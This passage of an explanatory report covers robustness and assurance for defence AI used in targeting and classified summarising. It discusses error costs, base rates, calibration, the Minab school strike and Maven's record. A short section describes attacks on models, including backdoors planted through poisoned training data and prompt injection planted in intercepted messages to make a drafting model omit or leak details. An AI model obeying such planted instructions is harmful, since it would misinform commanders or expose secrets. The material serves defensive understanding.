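# Robustness and assurance requirements for defence AI that makes high-stakes decisions on sensitive data

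## Defence AI systems, their failures and what assurance means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, identify objects, rank threats, recommend responses and write reports. Some of these systems influence decisions as serious as a missile strike and also hold information that an enemy would want, so they can contribute to an action that nobody should have taken or leak a secret. Before commanders rely on such a system, they need what engineers call assurance, which is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system will behave as required in its intended use.

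A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the United States defence department (the Pentagon). Maven combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes. This figure does not measure how many of the strikes were correct. Secrecy also limits how the Pentagon can develop such systems. James Mazol, another Pentagon official, said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres.

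The problems are easier to follow in a smaller, invented system. At a coalition headquarters, officers from several allied nations use an image-recognition model trained on secret satellite images. Each day the model checks 10,000 objects, of which 20 are missile launchers and the rest are things like lorries, sheds and fuel tankers. The system flags suspected launchers for strike review, in which officers decide whether to attack. A language model in the same system drafts summaries for the partner nations. Because only one object in 500 is a launcher, an image-recognition model that never flagged anything would classify 99.8% of the objects correctly but miss every launcher.

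### From sensor to consequence

A defence AI system might take a satellite image of a long vehicle under some trees, stored in a database with its time and location, and combine it with radar tracks, earlier sightings and written reports. A working group of the European Defence Agency (2025), in *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, lists this kind of fusion among the promising military uses of AI, along with extracting the information of interest and matching weapons to threats. The enemy can alter the scene with nets, paint or decoys, and an intruder or a disloyal insider could change the files or the database entries. The data can also degrade without tampering. The working group describes a sensor network that loses some of its sensors, leaving operators short of information they are used to having. Their mental workload rises, and they need extra time to gather what they can from other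 sources and to coordinate their decisions.

The model then processes the image and outputs a score, such as 0.93 that the vehicle is a launcher. That score depends on the image and on everything that happened in training, so anyone able to change the training images, their labels, the software libraries or the finished model file could have tampered with it, possibly months or years earlier. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an attacker with much weaker access, who can only send queries and read the answers, can still mount many of the attacks that extract information.

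Next, software compares the score with a threshold and turns it into a recommendation, which gives the reviewing officer a flag, a location and an image. Anyone who can change the threshold or the display can change the recommendation without altering the model. The language model receives the flags and the supporting reports and drafts a summary. Its inputs may include text the enemy wrote, such as an intercepted message or a captured document.

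The flag reaches an officer, who approves a strike, rejects it or asks for more information. A second officer reads the draft summary and decides whether to release it. An attacker can influence these people without breaking into a computer, for example by setting out so many decoys that reviewers start to hurry. Speed alone may have a similar effect. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics raised this worry about current targeting systems at a Washington hearing in September 2026. How much the officer adds also depends on what other information they have. The UK Ministry of Defence (2024), in *JSP 936 Part 1*, its policy on dependable AI, advises project teams to identify the operator's other sources of information, because these show how much influence the AI has on the decision.

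The chain ends with a missile launch or the release of a document from the headquarters. Neither can be undone once the missile hits or a partner's staff read the document. The people who control the partner's network can also copy the document, alter it or pass it on. Results can affect later models too, because developers often collect new data from a deployed model for the next round of training. If analysts record a destroyed tanker as a destroyed launcher, the mistake can become a training label.

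### The four errors

The chain ends in an action or a release, and each can go wrong by happening or by failing to happen.

| Error | Definition | In the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The system causes or recommends an action that nobody should have taken | It flags a fuel tanker as a launcher, and officers approve a strike |
| Wrong inaction | The system misses something that commanders should have acted on | A launcher passes as a lorry and fires the next morning |
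| Wrong disclosure | The system reveals information to someone not entitled to it | A summary shows a partner exactly when a satellite passes overhead |
| Wrong withholding | The system keeps information from someone who needs it and is entitled to it | A summary omits a launcher within range of that partner's troops |

Lowering the score needed to raise a flag helps the system catch more launchers, but it also flags more tankers by mistake. Similarly, a stricter release rule stops more secrets from getting out but also blocks more warnings. A system therefore can't be judged only by its wrong actions and wrong disclosures, because one that flagged and released nothing would commit neither error.

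A single accuracy figure is of limited help because it treats all mistakes alike. In *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, Britain's defence science laboratory, Dstl (2021), gives the medical example that telling sick people they are healthy may be worse than telling healthy people they are sick. The second mistake still leads to expensive treatment, so evaluators have to understand each type separately. The consequences of military mistakes vary even more widely, depending on who is near a target or who reads a sensitive document.

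Errors of action and errors of disclosure can also cause each other. Suppose a leaked summary reveals that the headquarters recognises launchers by the spacing of their wheels. The enemy could then cover the wheels with skirts, and the headquarters might fail to recognise the launchers and not act when it should.

### Who is entitled to know

Governments classify information by the harm its disclosure would cause. In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels. Information is Confidential if officials could reasonably expect its unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they could expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they could expect "exceptionally grave damage". The official who first classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies.

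According to The IT Law Wiki, a person generally needs three things to read classified information: a finding by the relevant agency head that they are eligible, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information. An analyst who tracks submarines may hold the highest clearance and still not be allowed to read about launchers. Need-to-know depends on a person's current task, which makes it harder for software to check than a classification level marked on a document.

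Several classification rules are directly relevant to an AI system that summarises and rewrites classified documents. Under Obama's order, people who summarise such documents must carry the sources' markings forward to the new document. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not. A filter that checks each sentence separately would therefore miss a paragraph that is classified only because of what its sentences reveal together. Secrets received from other governments are further restricted because the order presumes that their unauthorised disclosure causes damage.

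The UK Ministry of Defence requires a model built from classified data to have at least the same classification as that data, and tells developers to consider a higher one because the model aggregates so much material. Under this rule, the headquarters' image model would need at least the same classification as the satellite images used to train it, even if no one has shown that it leaks them.

Existing labels give the drafting model limited help. The American order requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified, but the European Defence Agency's working group found that militaries commonly set one level for a whole document. If a ten-page report is marked only "Secret", the marking does not show which sentences required that level.

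### Robustness, confidentiality, integrity and availability

Engineers want such a system to have four properties. Robustness means it stays correct when inputs differ from the training data, whether by chance or by an enemy's design. Confidentiality means information reaches only people entitled to it. Integrity means nobody has altered the data, the model or the outputs without authority. Availability means authorised users get timely and reliable access.

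A system can have any one of these properties and lack another. Suppose the model at the headquarters was trained on summer images and misses half the launchers when it snows. It has integrity, because nobody has tampered with it, but it is not robust. Developers retrain it on winter images and it now works in any weather, but a partner's technician finds that carefully chosen queries reveal which sites the satellites photographed, so it is robust but not confidential. Administrators then restrict access so severely that the duty officers cannot log in during an alert, which protects confidentiality but makes the system unavailable. When they restore access, the system answers every request promptly but lacks integrity, because an intruder swapped the model file during the confusion.

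Differences in vocabulary can mislead readers of the technical literature. Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" for any attack that forces a system to work against its intended purpose. This includes a net that fools the image model, even though the enemy never touches the model or its files. They also use "privacy" where security engineers would usually write "confidentiality".

### The main attacks

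An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. The attack happens while the system is in use, and the attacker needs to control only what the sensor records.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model so that the model later misbehaves. The tampering can plant a backdoor, also called a trojan, so that the model behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears, such as a painted mark on a vehicle's roof. Dstl warns that altering a small amount of data is enough to plant a backdoor.

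In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a given record was in its training data. An attacker could use this against the headquarters to confirm that a satellite had photographed a particular base.

Model inversion reconstructs features of the training data from the trained model. Vassilev and colleagues write that it produces images resembling a class of training examples but cannot directly recover the training images.

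In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack is possible because these models receive data and instructions through the same channel. A sentence planted in an intercepted message could make the drafting model leave a launcher out of a summary or include a restricted detail.

Cryptographic methods can keep the training data hidden throughout training, but the finished model may still reveal some of it to anyone who can query it. An attacker who extracts the model's parameters can also use them to mount stronger attacks of other kinds, including evasion.

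### What assurance means

Dstl describes assurance as a compelling case, but not a guarantee, that a system is trustworthy. The evidence comes partly from how the developers worked, such as where they got their data and who checked the labels, and partly from examining the finished product. It should include the results of deliberate attempts to make the system fail. Dstl's view is that an evaluator who has found no evidence against a system has probably not looked hard enough. For a complex system, engineers organise the evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

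The stated use matters as much as the evidence. For the UK Ministry of Defence, dependability is the extent to which a user can rely on a system to operate safely, securely and correctly in a given context, and confidence must be in proportion to that reliance. Evidence that the image model finds launchers in open desert gives little support for using it over forest. Even if it were shown to find them over forest, that would not support letting the language model write to partner nations.

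Testing supplies part of this evidence. In Dstl's terms, a test checks one function against a pass mark. Verification compares the system with its specification, and validation compares it with what the user needs. Official guidance on testing is fairly well developed. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) traces an imagined targeting programme through the Pentagon's rules for buying software, and rates their coverage of AI testing as explicit once the programme adds guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. Such guidance helps a programme decide what to measure, but someone must still argue that the measurements predict how the system will perform in a war, where an opponent will be trying to make them irrelevant.

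In certification, an authority decides that a product meets a set of rules, and the decision covers only what those rules cover. A military aircraft, for instance, needs certification that it is airworthy and a separate process, which the European Defence Agency's working group calls qualification, to demonstrate that it can perform its mission. Airworthiness certification alone would not show whether the aircraft's AI can find a launcher. Existing safety certification frameworks also assume deterministic systems, whose behaviour is fixed by their inputs and internal state, and do not accommodate the ways AI components fail, according to *White paper* (2026), a perspective on moving civilian research into defence.

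Cybersecurity approval allows a system to run on a network after checks of features such as access controls, encryption and known software flaws. A headquarters server could pass all these checks even if the model on it mistakes a launcher under camouflage netting for a shed. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires security analyses to cover both conventional risks and attacks on the AI itself, including misleading inputs and poisoned training data.

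## What wrong actions and wrong disclosures cost

Suppose testers find that the headquarters' image model detects 95% of launchers and raises a false alarm on only 1% of other objects. Both figures sound good. On an ordinary day, with 20 launchers among 10,000 objects, they lead to roughly these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other objects | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |

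Officers receive about 119 flags, of which 19 (16%) are correct, so a flag is far more likely to mark a lorry or a fuel tanker than a launcher. The model classifies 99.0% of the objects correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would score 99.8%. Choosing between the two on accuracy would therefore favour the one that finds no launchers.

The explanation is the base rate, the share of objects that are launchers. Other objects outnumber launchers 499 to 1, so a small error rate on them produces more flags than a high detection rate on the launchers. If officers moved the same model to a missile garrison where one object in ten is a launcher, 91% of its flags would be right. On a test set made up half of launchers and half of other objects, the figure would be 99%. Developers have good reason to build such test sets, because launchers are rare and they need enough of them to measure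 detection. As a result, 99% of a model's flags can be right in testing and only 16% in the field, without the model getting any worse at recognising either kind of object.

For 98% of the flags at the headquarters to be right, with 19 launchers still found each day, false alarms would have to fall from 100 a day to about two every five days, or roughly one for every 26,000 objects.

### How sure the system has to be

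Whether 98% is the right figure to aim for depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that an object is a launcher, and suppose for now that a flag leads to a strike and that correct outcomes cost nothing. If the system flags the object, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(wrong action), where C means "the cost of". If the system stays silent, the expected cost is p × C(wrong inaction). Flagging is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C(wrong action) is smaller than p × C(wrong inaction), which rearranges to:

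p > C(wrong action) / (C(wrong action) + C(wrong inaction))

The threshold for striking depends only on how bad a mistaken strike is relative to a missed launcher. If commanders judge that striking a tanker by mistake is 50 times as bad as missing a launcher, the threshold is 50/51, or 98%. If they judge the two equally bad, it is 50%. If the launcher may be about to fire on a city, they might judge missing it ten times as bad as a mistaken strike, which lowers the threshold to 1/11, or 9%.

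The same reasoning gives a rule for releasing text. Let q be the probability that a passage is sensitive, meaning that the partner who would read it is not entitled to it. Releasing the passage has an expected cost of q × C(wrong disclosure), and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C(wrong withholding). The headquarters should therefore release it only if:

q < C(wrong withholding) / (C(wrong withholding) + C(wrong disclosure))

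If withholding a harmless passage is 1/200 as bad as disclosing a sensitive one, a filter should release a passage only when the probability that it is sensitive is below 1/201, or about 0.5%. If withholding a warning that a launcher is in range of the partner's troops is 20 times as bad as withholding a routine passage, the limit for that warning rises to about 9%. A filter with one fixed limit will therefore be too strict for urgent warnings or too lax for everything else.

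Even correct outcomes involve some loss. A correct strike uses up a missile, may kill people nearby and shows the enemy what the headquarters can see. These losses raise the threshold for striking, though only slightly here. If a correct strike involves a fifth as much loss as missing a launcher, the threshold rises from 98.0% to 98.4%.

Human review changes the threshold much more. If the officers who review the flags catch nine false ones in ten, never reject a real launcher and have time to spare, a false flag does a tenth of the expected damage. The cost ratio drops from 50 to 5 and the threshold from 98% to 83%. If the officers trust the system too much and catch only one false flag in ten, the ratio is 45 and the threshold returns to about 98%. Engineers who lower the threshold because "a human will check" are relying on the reviewers' catch rate, which someone has to measure.

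### Calibration at both ends

Both rules use probabilities, but a model's scores are not necessarily probabilities. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 98% of the objects it scores at 0.98 are launchers. The strike rule depends on scores near 98% and the release rule on scores near 0.5%. Large errors in the middle of the range might not change any decision, but small errors near either threshold can do serious harm.

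Suppose the image model scores 100 objects at 0.99, but only 90 of them are launchers. If a missed launcher counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong strike as a loss of 50, flagging all 100 leads to ten wrong strikes and a loss of 500, while flagging none would have lost 90. Now suppose the release filter gives each of 1,000 passages a 0.3% chance of being sensitive, when the true share is 2%. If withholding a harmless passage counts as a loss of 1 and disclosing a secret as a loss of 200, releasing them all discloses 20 secrets and loses 4,000, while withholding them all would have lost 980. In both cases the operators follow the correct rule and do several times worse than if they had switched the system off.

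A single calibration figure for the whole model would probably hide this problem, because nearly all of the 10,000 daily objects are obvious sheds and lorries that score close to zero, and they dominate any average.

Changes in the base rate also spoil calibration. Suppose the model that scored the vehicle under the trees at 0.93 had learned from equal numbers of launchers and other objects. In that training set, a score of 0.93 meant odds of about 13 to 1 that the object was a launcher. At the headquarters, other objects are 499 times as common as launchers, so the same evidence gives odds of about 13 to 499, or a probability of 2.6%, even if every launcher and lorry looks exactly as it did in training. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new base rate. In a war they may not know it, because the enemy decides how many launchers and decoys to deploy.

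### Costs that differ in kind

Ratios such as 50 to 1 put very different harms on one scale. A wrong strike kills people, which cannot be undone, and it can also widen a war. When the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map, it hit a country that was not a party to the conflict. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, cites the bombing as a known example of the harm old target data can cause. The harm from such a mistake depends on how another government reacts, which no image model can estimate.

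Wrongly failing to act can kill as many people as a wrong action, but the mistake can sometimes be corrected. For example, a launcher that the model misses may still be there the next day.

A wrong disclosure cannot be undone either, though its harm arrives later and is harder to see. An enemy who learns the satellites' timetable might move vehicles only when none is overhead. Analysts at the headquarters would then see fewer launchers and might conclude that fewer existed. A leak may go unnoticed for months or forever, unlike a mistaken strike, which leaves wreckage and usually witnesses.

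This delay matters for anyone who sets thresholds from experience. Undiscovered errors are not recorded, so the recorded rate of wrong disclosures will be too low, and a release limit based on it will be too permissive. Wrong withholding is also hard to count, because a partner rarely knows about a warning it did not receive.

### Refusing to price lives

Many people would refuse to set a ratio like 50 to 1 at all. It means that burning one tanker and killing its driver is as bad as missing 50 launchers, and the driver's family would not accept that calculation as a justification. The people who choose the ratio are also rarely the people who die if it is too low. And the law of war forbids directing an attack at civilians whatever the expected benefit, so some outcomes are not supposed to be weighed against benefits at all.

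The usual answer is that every threshold implies a ratio, whether or not anyone states it. A commander who requires 90% certainty before striking acts as though a wrong strike were nine times as bad as a miss, and one who requires 99.9% acts as though it were 999 times as bad. Writing the ratio down at least lets other people challenge it. The arithmetic is correct but does not fully meet the objection. A person can follow a rule such as "never strike without two independent sources" because they think it is right, without believing that it expresses a ratio.

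Instead of putting a value on each error, commanders can set a maximum error rate and do as well as possible within it, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. They might allow at most one false strike flag in 100 days. The model checks 998,000 objects that are not launchers in that time, so it may wrongly flag about one in a million. Engineers then choose the threshold that finds the most launchers within that limit. If that is 8 of the 20 each day, commanders know that their limit leaves 12 unfound and can decide whether to accept this, buy better sensors or do without the system. The headquarters could likewise allow at most one sensitive passage in every 10,000 it releases, and release as much as it can within that limit.

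Even within the limit, commanders must still weigh false flags against missed launchers. If allowing ten false flags in 100 days instead of one would find two more launchers a day, commanders who refuse are giving up 200 launchers to avoid nine false flags. They are therefore treating a false flag as at least 22 times as bad as a miss. Whoever sets the limit must also specify what it is a percentage of. At the headquarters, one per cent of objects means 100 false flags a day, while one per cent of flags means one false flag in every hundred flags. Even a strict limit per strike does not cap the total number of mistaken strikes if the number of strikes grows. If one in a hundred of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran in 38 days had been wrong, there would have been 130 mistaken strikes.

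A simple limit also counts a struck tanker and a struck school as one error each. Planners can partly fix this by setting separate, tighter limits for places where many civilians may be. Limits and cost ratios seem to work best together. Accountable people would set the limits on wrong strikes and wrong disclosures, and cost ratios would guide the choice among settings within those limits.

### The Minab school strike

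On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during morning lessons. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 boys and girls, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Just Security reports at least 165 deaths. It says the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first missile and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room.

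The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The school had a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, and had been online for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains US target data, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly produced the coordinates from that listing without checking that it was current.

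An American intelligence analyst recorded alterations at the site in 2019, according to Zerkalo.az's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg report from 27 June 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which credits the findings to the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual typing. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

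The age of the imagery is only a partial explanation. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, according to The Decoder. If that is right, they date to about 2019, when the building had already been a school for several years, and they probably showed the fence and the new entrances. The label was older than the images, and whoever looked at them seems to have accepted it.

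The strike threshold limits how long such a label can be relied on. Suppose 1% of military sites become civilian each year and nobody corrects their entries. After two years, an entry that was certainly right at the start has a 98% chance of still being right, the minimum for a strike at a ratio of 50 to 1. Hitting a full school is surely worse than missing 50 launchers. At 1,000 to 1, the threshold is 99.9% and the entry becomes too old to act on after about five weeks, whereas the Minab entry had been wrong for about a decade.

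How much AI contributed is still in dispute. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. A week later Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the analysts compiling target lists. They said the compound would have been on a list the United States had built over decades, whereas the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thought an AI system was unlikely to have made this mistake, because a simple internet search would have turned up the school.

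In September a Bloomberg investigation reported a larger role for AI. Its sources were involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. According to EconoTimes's summary, they said that the Maven Smart System had included the school among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered the strike, but some retellings went further than its report. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is one of them, although its text lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts alongside the reliance on AI. On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the review.

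The March and September accounts mostly concern different steps, so both may be right. Albergotti's sources explain how the school stayed on the target list, and Bloomberg's explain how a site on the list became one of the first day's targets. The two steps may be connected. Just Security notes that if Maven took in the old codes without checking them, it would have passed on a human error with "a false aura of analytical confidence". The stale label is better supported than the account of Maven's recommendation, because satellite images and a preliminary military inquiry both point to it, while the evidence about the recommendation comes from anonymous sources describing a document the public cannot read.

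On either account, a failure to pass on information led to a wrong action. Someone inside the US government had the right information, but it didn't reach the planners who needed it because a tool was not connected. The result was the same as if a release filter had wrongly withheld it. Testing Maven's image recognition would not have exposed this fault, because a model can identify every building correctly and still inherit a wrong label from a database. Testers would have had to trace the label to its source and check when anyone had last confirmed it.

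Some targeting experts hope that software can do part of this by comparing target lists with public maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Under the threshold rule, such a check could be very sensitive, because a false alarm would take up a few minutes of somebody's time, while a missed school would lead to deaths. But planners also have to act on the alerts. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN reported on 8 July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency".

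Bloomberg's sources also said that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025.

The Pentagon's review might settle some of these questions. Lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since (Egypt Independent, 2026). In a July letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the analyst's concerns had gone unheeded and when the department would release its report. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the review had been almost finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff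 it would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest (cited in Crust News, 2026). There was no sign of publication by early December.

### What happened when Maven reached Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. Researchers would need to compare many strikes that used AI with many that did not, but the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study Airwars published on 18 November, instead compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. Project Maven's image-recognition models arrived at a base in Somalia that month, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

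Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of alleged strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven before December 2017 to more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. Airwars recorded 0.39 civilian deaths per strike in the first period and 0.52 in the second. If the rate had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, roughly 35 correspond to the greater number of strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. One would expect a faster targeting system to increase the number of strikes, so a limit on errors per strike gives civilians incomplete protection.

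The comparison cannot show that Maven caused either change. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Because the rule changed nine months before Maven arrived, the "before" period mixes strikes under both sets of rules. The records changed too, since the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information for the years before 2019, as Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains. The gap could also easily have arisen by chance, because the numbers are small: one in seven of 64 is about nine strikes, and one in five of 153 is about 31.

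Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that the AI reduced harm. This is a fair reply to those who say it did, including a Palantir spokesperson who told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians. The lack of evidence does not show that AI increased harm either. The Pentagon could do much to resolve the question by recording which strikes used AI and letting independent researchers compare them with strikes that did not.

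Manson reports that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. It is unclear how far these figures apply to Somalia, because developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

Shabibi also describes a strike that followed a correct detection. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. He said the people inside were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. In a test of vehicle detection, Maven's result would have counted as a success. The measured rate of wrong actions also depends on who decides which actions were wrong. The US military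 rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so its records may not list the strike as an error.

### Two ways to misclassify a document

The problem that kept the 2019 note from the planners in Minab is common enough that the Pentagon has a word, "stovepiped", for information stuck in one system or office. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that on 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated classification procedures for stovepipes and ordered a trial of AI to replace those procedures. Within six months, the Pentagon is to begin a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single authoritative reference for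 original classification decisions, which are the first rulings on how secret a piece of information is.

Hundreds of officials make these classification decisions today. An Air Force notice in August described outdated documentation, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that under-classified information can expose a plan or a capability to an adversary. Over-classified information may get stuck in review and never reach a coalition partner who needs it.

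Wallin expects that automation could reduce both kinds of error, and thinks the vast majority of the information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. If he is right, the base-rate problem applies here too. Suppose one page in a hundred is sensitive. A program that marked every page as harmless would be 99% accurate and would release every secret in the archive. With 140 million pages, even a good program that wrongly released one page in 10,000 would release 14,000 by mistake, and an enemy who combined them might learn more than any single page reveals. Wallin also worries that errors could spread faster with AI, and that adversaries could reach the material through allies with weaker security.

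The trial will be informative only if the Pentagon measures under- and over-classification separately. Past human decisions contain the over-classification that Feinberg wants to remove, so if testers used them as the benchmark, ACME could score perfectly by repeating it. Testers would need a sample of pages that several experts had judged afresh, with enough sensitive pages to estimate how many the program lets through. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use or whether it had concerns about using them for this work, and Wallin questioned whether the trial was long enough. Even a longer trial would reveal wrongly withheld documents more readily than wrongly released ones, because people waiting for a document can complain, while an enemy who learned something from a released page would have reason to keep quiet.

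## What defence rules require before an AI system is used

The coalition headquarters must satisfy several sets of rules before it switches its system on. The law of war applies to every strike, national policies apply depending on whose officers run the system, and secrecy rules cover whatever the system reads and writes. Most of these rules describe the kinds of evidence officials must gather, but none sets a maximum rate of wrong actions or wrong disclosures.

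### The law of war

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is the main treaty on how armed forces may attack. Article 48 requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they doubt whether a school or a house is in military use, Article 52 requires them to presume that it is not.

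These duties fall on planners and commanders, whatever software they use. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a vehicle because the model scored it at 0.93. A lawyer would ask what else the officer could feasibly have checked, such as a second image or a partner's records. Commanders cannot waive the duty to check in an emergency. But what is feasible depends on the time available, and the treaty does not settle whether commanders may rely on a lack of time when their own fast software caused it.

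Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and does not have to disclose the result. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means or method of warfare". The United States never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the duties to distinguish and to take feasible precautions, and its own policies require legal reviews of weapons.

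Some governments want stricter rules. In September 2025, 42 states issued a non-binding statement calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The protocol also doesn't cover wrongful disclosure, so a country that leaks its own satellite timetable doesn't violate it.

### Weapons that select their own targets

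The main U.S. policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

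The military service that develops the weapon must show through realistic tests that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also stay within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the head of acquisition reviews the weapon in place of the head of research, alongside the other two officials. The three check the test results, the operators' training, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use, and they confirm that developers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The weapon needs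 new approval if the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them.

Under the directive's definition of failure, a weapon that never fires would fail. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so they have to consider failures to act as well as wrong actions. The directive does not give a figure for "acceptable", but it makes the head of research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

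Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the directive's testing requirements still apply. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, identify the weapon, and give the reason and expected duration. Congress does not have to approve the waiver, and the weapon may already be in use by the time its members hear of it.

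Both officials and critics have misdescribed what the directive requires of humans. It does not require a human operator to be in the loop, as Michael Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Somebody must activate the weapon, but it may choose its targets afterwards. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* later said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The Pentagon's January AI strategy does not mention the directive's requirement for human judgement, but Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that the strategy had "apparently" removed it. The strategy orders officials to bring existing AI policy into line with its own directions, so the critics had some reason to worry about later changes.

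### Software that only recommends

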